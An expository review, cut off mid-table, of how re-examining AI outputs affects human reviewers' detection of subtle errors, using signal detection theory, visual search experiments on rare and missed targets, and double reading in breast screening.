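# Second Looks in Human Oversight of AI: How Re-examining Outputs Affects the Detection of Subtle Errors and Deception

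## Kinds of second look and how detection is measured

Human oversight of AI usually means that a person reads a system's output and decides whether to approve it. For example, a reviewer might have a queue of AI answers, one minute to check each, and permission to reopen earlier ones before submitting the batch. Most of the answers are fine, but a few contain a wrong figure, an invented citation or a claim worded to mislead, and these look like the rest. When the reviewer reopens one of them, they may find an error they missed the first time, or they may miss it again and become slightly more confident that the answer is sound.

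Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for human oversight where the risks are high, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably. How reliably they do so depends partly on how they inspect outputs. A single pass is one inspection followed by a final decision. A second look is any further inspection of an output, whether by the same reviewer or a colleague. Comparative inspection means judging an output next to an alternative answer, version or argument. Slowed inspection includes an imposed delay, a required step or a minimum time, such as an "accept" button that stays grey for thirty seconds. These kinds can overlap. For example, a reviewer who reopens an answer and judges it against a rival answer is taking a second look that is also comparative.

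### What changes between one look and the next

A second look may change the time spent on the output, the reviewer, the information available, and whether the reviewer knows the first verdict. Many studies change several of these at once, so a higher catch rate in those studies cannot be attributed to any one change.

The simplest kind of second look is to spend more time checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models checking as a search. If a defect is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, one minute of checking finds about 18% of defects, five minutes 63% and ten minutes 86%. Each additional minute finds fewer defects than the one before, which matters when a reviewer has to divide a fixed amount of time among many outputs.

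A new reviewer brings different knowledge and reading habits, and may immediately catch an error the first reviewer would miss repeatedly. But two reviewers with the same training may also share a blind spot.

New information might be the source document, a failed test or a rival answer. A rival answer also changes the reviewer's task from judging one answer to choosing between two. In the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) points out that someone who has to pick the stronger of two items needs no threshold for how strong is strong enough. This is an advantage of comparative inspection only if one of the answers is sound, because a reviewer who must choose between two flawed answers will choose a flawed one.

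Knowing the first verdict can bias a second reader towards it or against it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of pairing people with an AI by recombining human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. In the first, a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. In the second, the person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Separate judgment was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but it was worse at stopping wrong AI answers. When the person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice kept their own correct judgment 80% of the time.

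Much of that 80% looks like stubbornness. When the AI was right, people who had disagreed with it changed their minds in only 34% of cases, whereas tiebreakers sided with it in 71%. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, stubbornness caused more errors than it prevented. That balance is different for a reviewer whose only job is to catch the AI's errors. The tiebreakers were also different people who knew different things, so the comparison doesn't show how much the knowledge alone contributes.

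### Misses, false alarms and where the reviewer draws the line

A miss is a flawed item that the reviewer passes as sound, and a false alarm is a sound item that the reviewer flags as flawed. The number of each depends on prevalence, the share of inspected items that are flawed. At a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer who flags nothing is right 99% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight.

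Reviewers' beliefs about how common errors are can also determine how much they check. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the system drafting its briefs made errors a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment tested only one model, which was given explicit costs, and people may behave differently.

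Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates two reasons why one reviewer catches more than another. Suppose every item leaves the reviewer with some impression of how wrong it looks. Flawed items look worse on average, but the impressions are noisy: some sound items look bad and some flawed ones look fine. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells flawed items from sound ones, whatever their readiness to flag. In the theory it is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, with the symbol d′. The criterion, c, is how much evidence a reviewer wants before flagging an item. Both follow from two rates that an experimenter can count:

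d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, or one minus the miss rate. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. When c is zero, the line sits midway between the two averages. A reviewer who flags readily has a negative c.

A reviewer can therefore miss fewer errors just by flagging more items, without getting any better at telling flawed items from sound ones. Wixted illustrates this with two hypothetical people in a memory test, and the same numbers can be applied to review. Reviewer A flags 84% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones, while Reviewer B flags 98% and 50%. B misses only 2% of errors and A misses 16%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. The difference is that B's threshold for flagging an item is one standard deviation lower. If a reviewer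 went from A's rates to B's between a first and second look, a study that counted only caught errors would show a large improvement.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticize decades of research on why people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them over time. Detection may fall because people become less sensitive to the signals or more cautious about reporting them, and when false alarms are near zero from the start, the data cannot separate the two. The same problem arises in grading reviewers, since a test that counted only catches would give top marks to someone who flagged everything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use signal detection theory to score checking tasks in a proposed test of how well people work with AI.

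Experiments have found such shifts in criterion in both language models and people. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models accept or reject an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how much detail they were given about the assistant's checking. Pooled hit rates stayed above 99%, but in the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the detail increased. The evidence against every planted error was visible, so the experiment did not test well-hidden errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to answer yes than those who worked without AI, and the study found no significant effect on sensitivity.

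*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that a training session on AI-generated images raised analysts' sensitivity (d′) by 0.36, with no significant change in criterion. Ideally, a second look would have the same effect, but asking people to be more suspicious may not achieve it. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of AI advice in an image-classification task performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

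In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI judge of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, well below that of Wixted's invented pair. The experts did not always act on the errors they caught. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error, and 17% where it was correct.

### Misses that recur and misses that do not

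Whether a second look finds what the first one missed depends on whether misses repeat, which a single hit rate does not show. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024), in which people searched the same displays twice for a letter, distinguishes two kinds of miss. A stochastic miss happens by chance, such as when attention lapses or the eye skips a line, and may not recur on another look. A deterministic miss recurs whenever the same reviewer looks in the same way, perhaps because they do not know the rule that the answer breaks.

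Let d be the share of errors that the reviewer can never find this way (a different quantity from d′, despite the letter), and let s1 and s2 be the chance-miss rates on the rest at the first and second look. One look misses d + (1 − d)·s1 of the errors. For two looks:

joint miss rate = d + (1 − d)·s1·s2

The reviewer misses unreachable errors on both looks, but misses a reachable one only by missing it by chance each time. The formula assumes that d stays the same across looks and that the chance misses are independent.

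A hypothetical reviewer misses 30% of errors on one look. If all the misses are stochastic, two looks miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If all are deterministic, two looks still miss 30%. In a mixed case, the reviewer always misses 20% of errors (d = 0.2) and has a 0.125 chance of missing each of the others on each look. One look then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%, two miss 21.25%, and three miss about 20.2%. More looks can't bring the rate below 20%. Results from the first look alone can't distinguish these three cases, because the miss rate is 30% in each.

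Lijo's search curve describes the case where every miss is stochastic. If one minute of review leaves 30% of defects unfound, two minutes leave 9%, whether or not the reviewer takes a break between them. Such a model leaves out errors the reviewer cannot see, so it will overstate the value of extra minutes wherever those errors are common.

One can estimate d by showing a reviewer the same items twice. Li and colleagues derive d = (P12 − P1·P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12), where P1 and P2 are the miss rates on the two looks and P12 is the share of errors missed both times. For the mixed reviewer, this is 0.1225 / 0.6125, which again gives 0.2.

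Whether an error is unreachable depends on how the reviewer looks for it. Suppose the second look includes a source document that makes half of the unreachable errors detectable, and the reviewer misses these by chance at the same rate as errors that were already reachable. The joint miss rate then falls to 12.5%, far lower than any amount of plain rereading could achieve.

### What the extra catches cost

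A second look takes time, and it can also raise more false alarms. Suppose the mixed reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 10 of them flawed, and each look raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones, independently of the other look. An output counts as flagged if either look flags it. One look catches 7 errors and raises about 50 false alarms. Two looks catch about 7.9 errors and raise about 97 false alarms, because each sound output has a 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, chance of being flagged at least once.

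| Inspection | Errors missed | Caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 30% | 7.0 | 49.5 | 2.17 |
| Two looks, all misses stochastic | 9% | 9.1 | 96.5 | 2.64 |
| Two looks, mixed (d = 0.2) | 21.25% | 7.9 | 96.5 | 2.09 |
| Two looks, all misses deterministic | 30% | 7.0 | 96.5 | 1.82 |

The last column gives d′ for the whole procedure, whether one look or two, as if it were a single reviewer. For the mixed reviewer, d′ falls from 2.17 to 2.09 even though the reviewer catches more errors. Under this rule, the second look works only as a looser criterion. It catches less than one additional error and adds 47 false alarms, or about 54 for each additional error caught. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than about 54 needless investigations.

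The calculation may overstate how many false alarms a second look adds, because the same ones can recur. A clumsy but correct sentence that looked wrong the first time will probably look wrong again, and if every false alarm recurred, the total would stay at about 50. The rule for combining the looks matters at least as much. If an output counted as flagged only when both looks flagged it, the mixed reviewer would catch about 6 errors instead of 7.9. Under that rule, if false alarms were independent, the reviewer would wrongly flag only two or three of the thousand outputs.

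## Rare-target search when people can take back an answer

The calculations above used a fixed miss rate for the reviewer. In practice, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 in a simulated airport baggage screening task. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets in real cancer screening and airport baggage checks at well below 1%.

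Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. After a long run of empty displays, people may give up sooner, often before they reach the target. They may also look straight at the target but want more evidence before they report it. Or answering "absent" may become a habit, so that they press the key just as they recognise the target. The cause matters here because it affects whether people can correct their answer without looking again. Someone who pressed the key out of habit knows there was a target and could do so, but someone who quit before reaching the target doesn't know they missed it.

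### Correcting an answer after the display has gone

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this by giving people a way to take back an answer. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among photographs of toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables. Each display held between 3 and 18 objects and stayed up until the participant pressed a key for "present" or "absent". It then vanished, and the next one appeared half a second later. Ten participants also had a correction key, which reversed their answer to the previous display. Nobody was told whether their answers were right.

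Each participant searched 1,400 displays. A tool was present in half of one set of 200, 10% of another set of 200, and 2% of the remaining 1,000.

| Displays with a tool | Misses, no correction key | Misses with key, before corrections | Misses with key, after corrections | False alarms, no key | False alarms, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.70% | 0.80% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
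| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

Without the key, misses tripled as tools became rare. With it, the differences between the three prevalence levels were no longer statistically significant. Before corrections, the two groups missed tools at about the same rates, so having the key didn't noticeably change how carefully people searched. The improvement came from the corrections. In the 2% block, the ten people with the key saw a total of 200 tools. They initially missed about 54 and later corrected about 34 of those misses. Of all corrections, 94.4% fixed a miss, and people almost never used the key to withdraw a correct answer.

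The display had already gone when participants pressed the correction key, so they were retracting an answer without a second look and must have registered something about the tool before it vanished. Fleck and Mitroff leave open whether people were using a lingering visual impression of the display or had recognised the tool in time but could not stop the keypress. The timing of the answers also suggests that people knew about some of their mistakes. In the group without the key, responses were 161 milliseconds slower just after a missed rare tool than just before it, although participants had received no on-screen feedback about the error. They had also been speeding up before misses, with responses 231 milliseconds faster than in the run-up to a hit.

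The group with the key took back nearly two thirds of its misses at 2% prevalence, which suggests that many were slips. Hit and false-alarm rates alone would have suggested instead that people saw equally well but had become more cautious about reporting a tool. For the group without the key, the average rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, while the criterion (c) rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. (These figures are rough, since each rests on only six or seven false alarms.) A habitual "absent" keypress lowers both hits and false alarms, just as a stricter criterion does, so the two explanations cannot be separated using d′ and c.

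### Why correction fails with harder targets

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a harder task, searching realistic X-ray images of luggage. The low-prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. Reviewing this work in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) conclude that slips of the hand explain the extra misses in simple searches among few items. In harder searches, neither letting people correct their answers nor requiring them to confirm each one eliminated the extra misses. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, are more sceptical of the original result. They cite two failed replications, including one of their own, and add that one of the original researchers later reported the low-prevalence effect.

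The difference probably arises because searchers don't know when they have missed a harder target. Fleck and Mitroff's objects stood apart on a white background, and most people can easily recognise an object such as a hammer. In an X-ray of a suitcase, objects overlap and a weapon may lie at an unfamiliar angle. A screener can look at the weapon without recognising it, or move on before reaching it. Either way, they believe "absent" was the right answer and have no reason to take it back.

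In an eye-tracking experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched displays of 24 letter-like shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of displays. In the ordinary version of the task, they missed 32% of the targets. In more than half of these misses (17.8% of displays with a target), they had never looked directly at the target, so a correction key would be little use. When they correctly answered "absent", they had looked at only 16 or 17 of the 24 shapes on average.

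How fast people search also matters. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty keypresses explain many of the radiologists' misses. (The discussion of breast screening below covers whether rarity itself affects clinicians.) They thought the lesson might apply better to baggage screening, where an inspection lasts three to five seconds, and suggested letting screeners rewind the conveyor belt. Rewinding would allow a real second look, because the bag would be back on the screen, but their experiment did not test it.

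### Slower responses, paired searchers and bursts of targets

In a 2007 series of seven experiments on remedies, Wolfe and colleagues gave participants "speeding tickets" for very fast responses. People slowed down but still missed many of the rare targets, although taking longer should help if they miss targets because they quit early. Fleck and Mitroff objected that the penalty may have given people a second task, watching the clock, or taught them to wait before starting to search. It may also have added too little time to overcome the habit of answering "absent".

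The objection is plausible, because people who choose to search for longer do find more. Among the 141 students Peltier and Becker tested, the time people took to answer "absent" correlated very strongly (0.79) with their accuracy on rare targets, measured as hits minus false alarms. But this correlation compares different people, and the slower ones also tended to have better visual working memory and attentional control, so the extra time may not be what made them accurate. A minimum time per item also wouldn't ensure that people spend that time searching.

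Showing people what they have skipped does not seem to be enough either. In *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, researchers tracked people's eyes and gave them feedback on where they had looked. One of the four experiments appeared to show a benefit, but the other three did not, and in some cases the feedback made performance worse. To encourage a more thorough search, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe presented half of the items first and added the rest a second later, but this did not help either.

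Wolfe and colleagues also had two people search the same images. According to Chen and Howe, the pair missed about as many targets as its better member would have missed alone, because the two tended to miss the same targets. Later evidence is mixed, since Kunar and colleagues found that double reading did reduce the effect.

Another approach was to add common targets alongside the rare ones. When people were looking for any tool, seeing one tool often made them better at finding a rarer one. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not make them better at finding a gun that appeared in 1%.

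The most successful remedy was to insert bursts of frequent targets. Participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage at 2% prevalence without feedback. They also searched ten interspersed blocks of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. Misses on the rare targets fell to about the level seen in the bursts, but false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only loosened the criterion. Their effect fades over a few dozen displays, so they must be repeated. Schwark and colleagues got a similar shift by falsely telling people, on 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty, that they had missed a target. Both hits and false alarms rose.

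Another approach is to ask people which item looks most like the target, whether or not a target is there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in the three experiments of *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. The drawback is that people then pick something out of every display, including the great majority that have no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step in which participants decided whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect returned at that step. Participants rejected the item they had picked more often when targets were rare.

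### Probe trials

Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra targets could be spread through the task instead of bunched into bursts. They added probe trials that always contained a target, and marked the target with a red circle for three seconds after the participant answered. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

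In the first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays of L shapes for a T, which appeared in 10% of the displays. Each student did this once as a control and once with 50 extra displays, presented either in a burst in the middle or as scattered probes. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays about equally.

The second experiment showed that the benefit depends on which target the probes contain. Its 160 participants searched for two targets, a T and an O, and the experimenters varied how many of the probes contained each. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more its detection improved. When all the probes contained one letter, detection of the other did not improve.

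The eye-tracking experiment suggests why. Probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, although people looked at about the same number of shapes before giving up. With probes, they looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter that most of the probes had contained. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement. There was no significant change in how often people looked at a target but failed to recognise it.

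A final experiment, with 81 participants, compared probes with and without feedback. Overall, the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the gain did not depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mostly by making the target seem more common. But feedback did seem to help with the letter that appeared in only a fifth of the probes, since people got better at detecting that letter only if they had received feedback.

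Probes did not significantly increase false alarms in any of the four experiments, so they look better than bursts, which increased both hits and false alarms. But false alarms were so rare that Becker and colleagues could not calculate d′, so a looser criterion could explain some of the extra hits with probes, as in the studies that Skinner and Giesbrecht criticized.

Chen and Howe had tried a similar idea with faint targets on a noisy background, which are easier to confuse with something harmless. They compared two ways of using the same amount of effort. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used for extra images with known targets, which raised the overall prevalence from 4% to 44%. People then searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before answering "absent", compared with 13.5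 under the first procedure. In the second experiment, which used more tumour-like targets, hits and false alarms both rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. The number of searchers and the reviewing procedure changed along with the prevalence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of probes. It does suggest that probes may increase false alarms when judgments are harder, even though they apparently didn't in easier searches.

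When people check AI answers, the probes would be known errors planted in the queue. Becker and colleagues' later experiments added 50 probes to every 150 real displays, which is a third more work. If the result of the second experiment carries over to AI review, planting invented citations would do little to help reviewers notice wrong figures.

An undo button takes much less work, but it helps only with errors that reviewers notice unprompted after answering, such as clicking "approve" instead of "reject", or realising that a date was wrong just as the next answer loads. Such slips are most likely when someone is approving short, simple items every few seconds. A reviewer who spends a minute on each answer is more like Fleck and Mitroff's radiologists, and most of the errors they miss will probably be ones they never reached or ones they read and accepted. An organisation could check this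 by planting errors and counting how many of the missed ones reviewers correct without reopening the answer. If they correct very few, catching the rest will require changing how people inspect answers.

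## The same search display shown twice

Before changing how people inspect something, it helps to know how much they would catch by simply looking again. Li and colleagues measured this by showing people every search display twice. In their first experiment, 20 psychology students looked for a T among Ls. The letters were white on a plain grey background and turned at various angles. Each display held 18 or 36 letters, half the displays contained a T, and the letters stayed up until the student answered. The researchers shuffled both copies of 300 displays into one run of 600, so a display could return immediately or hundreds of displays later, and nothing marked it as a repeat.

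Students had one second after each answer to take it back. The researchers left out any display on which a student did so, along with its twin. The remaining misses were therefore ones the students hadn't noticed, unlike many in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment.

### Estimating the two kinds of miss

The experiment measures each person's miss rates at the two showings, P1 and P2, and the share of targets they missed both times, P12. If every miss is stochastic, P12 should equal P1 × P2. If every miss is deterministic, P12 should equal the smaller of P1 and P2. A mixture of the two kinds of miss puts P12 between these values.

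The formula given earlier converts that position into an estimate of d, the share of targets beyond the person's reach:

d = (P12 − P1·P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

The numerator is the share of double misses beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the share of targets found both times. To see why the formula works, suppose a person can find only a share 1 − d of the targets. They find 1 − P1 of all targets on the first look and 1 − P2 on the second. If the looks are independent for the findable targets, the share found both times is (1 − P1)(1 − P2) / (1 − d). Counting gives every quantity except d, so the equation can be solved for d. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting the fish that turn up in both.

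Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) report data we can apply it to in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*. They made the letters harder to tell apart by letting the two lines of each T and L cross. In displays of 18 letters, people missed 41% of targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times, compared with the 15% expected by chance alone. People found 43% of the targets on both looks, so d is about 0.052 / 0.43, or 12%. The chance-miss rates on the remaining targets are about 33% for the first look and 27% for the second.

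This is only a rough estimate, because averaging over people with different miss rates makes misses appear to recur more often than chance would predict. For example, if one person misses 10% of targets and another misses 50%, all by chance, their average miss rate is 30%, which would predict double misses on 9% of targets. Their actual average rate of double misses is 13%. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating d separately for each person.

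Differences between targets cause a similar problem that is harder to avoid. Suppose one person misses half of the targets 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The overall miss rates are again 30% after one look and 13% after two, and the formula gives a d of about 7.5%, although this person could find every target. The formula would also predict that 8.9% of targets remain unfound after three looks, but the true figure is 6.3%. So a positive d shows that a person tends to miss some targets repeatedly, but not that they could never find them.

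### Clear letters and faint ones

In the first experiment, d did not differ significantly from zero, so the misses were almost entirely due to chance. The students showed no pattern of missing the same targets twice, as they would have if they had habitually skipped one corner of the screen. They answered slightly faster at the second showing and made fewer chance misses, probably because of practice.

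Experiments 2a and 2b, with 21 people each, replaced the plain background with mottled noise that roughly resembled the texture of a mammogram, and used letters that ranged from clear to faint. People missed more targets, and d was well above zero in both experiments. The repeated misses came mostly from the faint targets, which were harder to see but still visible. Misses of the clearer targets were still largely due to chance.

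People were again faster with practice. On the second showing, they correctly judged a display to be empty about 0.55 seconds sooner in Experiment 2a and 0.97 seconds sooner in 2b. But their rate of chance misses did not fall significantly.

A harder task doesn't necessarily produce more repeated misses. Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 44% of the targets with crossed lines overall, yet the researchers estimated that about 80% of the misses were stochastic in displays of 18 letters and about 90% in displays of 36. (They used a simpler measure than d, based on how far P12 lay between the two predictions.) In another experiment, 34 people missed 31% of targets in tight clusters of letters and 22% of targets elsewhere, but about 70% of the misses in the clusters were still stochastic. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that when items are crowded together, people move their eyes on before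 processing all of them, and that chance mostly determines which ones they leave out.

A later experiment traced repeated misses of faint targets to the targets themselves. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, included displays with two Ts and showed each display twice. When both Ts were clear, people made a miss at both showings of 4.8% of the displays, about what chance would produce. When one was faint, the figure was 17.8%, and the excess came from people missing the same T twice. Missing one T at the first showing and the other at the second was no more common than chance predicts, though it should have been if the background as a whole had been confusing people.

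### A dot, a moving window and boxes

Li and colleagues next tried three aids for directing attention during the second look, each with 20 new people and the displays from Experiment 2b. Half of the displays came with the aid at the second showing, and the rest never did.

In Experiment 3a, a yellow dot jumped to a random place every half second. In 3b, an outlined square a third as tall as the screen spiralled outwards from the centre, and people were told to follow it. Neither aid reduced deterministic or chance misses. In 3c, a yellow box surrounded every letter, whether T or L. This reduced misses, mainly deterministic ones. The estimate of d fell significantly, but the chance-miss rate did not.

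The boxes also slowed people down. Without boxes, people judged empty displays 0.62 seconds faster at the second showing than at the first, but with boxes they were 0.53 seconds slower, a difference of 1.15 seconds. When a T was present, the difference was 0.42 seconds.

To draw the boxes, the software needed the position of every letter, though not which one was the T. The dot and the window used no information about the display, and Li and colleagues doubt that an aid without such information would help unless it forced people to examine everything. Their example is military analysts who divided large aerial photographs into a grid and marked off each square as they checked it. They also cite an experiment by Nartker and colleagues in which people searched for several kinds of target. Of three remedies, only a full checklist, with a separate answer for each kind of target, reduced misses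 of the harder kinds. The grid and the checklist both take much longer than an ordinary search.

Dividing the image may still help if people can't ignore the divisions. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* reports better search accuracy when people see an image as a rapid series of segments. In Experiment 3b, by contrast, the rest of the display stayed visible around the moving square, so people could look elsewhere.

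In 2025, Li and colleagues repeated the box experiment in a laboratory with an eye tracker. Twenty students completed 768 trials. The boxes appeared on the first copy of half the displays and on the second copy of the rest, which separated the effect of the boxes from the effect of seeing a display again. The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest targets, which differed from the background by 15 steps on a 256-step grey scale. A second experiment, with 20 more students and 576 trials, gave the same result.

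Without boxes, people who missed one of the faintest Ts had usually not looked near it. With boxes, they looked much nearer to the T, and when they still missed it, they had usually looked at it without recognising it. The boxes therefore helped mostly by making people look where they had not looked before. A faint letter that doesn't attract the eye at the first showing is just as faint at the second.

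The boxes slowed people less in the laboratory experiments than in the online one. For the faintest targets, they did not significantly slow people in either laboratory experiment. But in the second, they slowed people on clearer targets without reducing misses, probably because people stopped to examine faint Ls they would otherwise have skipped.

For an AI answer, the equivalent of the boxes would be to mark every figure, citation and factual claim for checking, including the sound ones. This might help a reviewer who skims past a figure in the middle of a paragraph, but it would also add time for every sound claim, which is most of them. A later section covers highlighting only the parts that look suspicious.

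### Failing to look, failing to recognise and misjudging

Boxes helped with one of three types of error that cause people to miss a target. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes this classification, which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody developed in the 1970s by tracking the eyes of clinicians reading chest X-rays. In a search error, the reader never looks at the target. In a recognition error, they look at it briefly and move on. In a decision error, they look at it for a long time or return to it repeatedly but still don't report it. Of the lung nodules the clinicians missed, about 30% were due to search errors, 25% to recognition errors and 45% to decision errors.

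A second look at the same display can help a reader find a target they missed because of the path their eyes happened to take. According to Wu and Wolfe, people's eye movements differ substantially each time they view an image, so the second path may well cross the target. A second look is less likely to help if the target is faint or if the reader always skips that part of the image.

Asking readers to concentrate on the parts they skipped may not work, because people have poor memory for where they have looked. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

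Recognition errors are also partly due to chance. In *Fixated but Failed to See*, Nir, Auerbach-Asch and Deouell (2026) had people search for easily recognisable people, animals and objects. People failed to recognise a target 26% of the times their eyes landed on it. Wolfe and colleagues report that when radiologists' eyes land right next to a lesion in a mammogram, their next eye movement goes to the lesion only about half the time. Their eyes usually return to the area later, which is why they don't miss half of all cancers. A second look gives them more chances to return to it.

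Decision errors are the least likely to change, since the reader has already examined the target and would be judging the same evidence again. The reader might still decide differently in a borderline case, or if something prompted them to reconsider. Krupinski and Borah describe an experiment in which six radiology residents searched 40 chest images, half of them with nodules, for 15 seconds each and then looked at them again. In one session, the second view had circles around every spot where the resident's gaze had rested for more than a second in total, while in the other it had none.

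The plain second look did not change detection performance. The circles improved performance by 16%, and the residents found more nodules without raising more false alarms. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel report that the circles gave radiologists a 20% advantage over a plain second look, and that their false alarms fell. The circles mainly targeted decision errors, because they marked spots the readers had already examined at length. In the feedback experiments described earlier, showing people the areas they had skipped did not reliably help.

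Six residents are too few to show that plain second looks are useless, but this is a rare test of the same person re-examining the same item. The result is also consistent with Kundel's figures. If nearly half of missed nodules are decision errors, a second look at the same image can correct fewer misses than it would in a search for clear letters.

### Looking again immediately

The two copies of a display in Li and colleagues' first experiment were about 200 trials apart on average. A reviewer who rereads an AI answer straight away may benefit less, because lapses of attention can last more than one look. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, reanalysed several sets of search data and found that errors followed soon after other errors more often than expected by chance, especially in tasks without feedback.

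Ernst and Wolfe (2026), in *I'll ask you again*, tested what happens when a missed target reappears immediately. People searched pictures of objects for three specific images or for anything from three categories. Whenever they missed a target, the next display contained it again, in a new place and among new objects. On these repeat displays, people found 80% of the specific targets and 62% of the category targets, compared with 94% and 85% on ordinary displays.

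Most of the misses were therefore recoverable, but people were much more likely than usual to miss the target again. This could be because their lapses continued, or because the targets people miss tend to be harder to find. When people did find the repeated target, they looked at it sooner than they looked at targets in ordinary displays. Ernst and Wolfe suggest that people had partly processed it the first time.

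All these experiments used pictures or letters, and Li and colleagues put a T in half of their displays. When targets are rarer, people may give up sooner, and the experiments don't show whether they would then miss the same target again. Li and colleagues mention typos and tumours as things people overlook, but they tested neither, and they make no claim about errors of fact or logic. Their participants knew what a T looked like, whereas a wrong figure in an AI answer can look just like a correct one, so a reviewer may read it carefully each time and have no reason to doubt it.

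An organisation could estimate d for its own reviewers by planting errors in AI answers and showing them the same answers again days later. But people will probably remember a paragraph of text better than one of 300 arrangements of letters. If they remember approving an answer, they may approve it again without checking it carefully. A miss that began as a chance lapse would then look deterministic.

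## Two readings of every mammogram

When someone else takes the second look, they have no earlier verdict of their own to sway them. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe work this way. Two trained readers each examine every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In some programmes, one vote is enough to recall her. Others ask the two readers to reach a consensus or use arbitration, in which a third reader or a group settles each disagreement.

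A false alarm here is the recall of a woman who doesn't have cancer. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity".

### What the second reader adds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed up 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two readers had judged separately. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Each additional cancer came with about 6.5 false alarms, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first readers found.

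Arbitration can remove many of these false alarms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England, where all disagreements go to arbitration. The table uses the counts for the 382,490 women whose second reader was blinded, meaning that the computer system hid the first reader's verdict. The hit rates count 724 cancers as misses because they emerged within three years in women the programme had not recalled.

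| Procedure | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 19,456 | 3,066 | 16,390 | 75% | 2.4 |
| Second reader alone | 18,103 | 3,226 | 14,877 | 79% | 2.6 |
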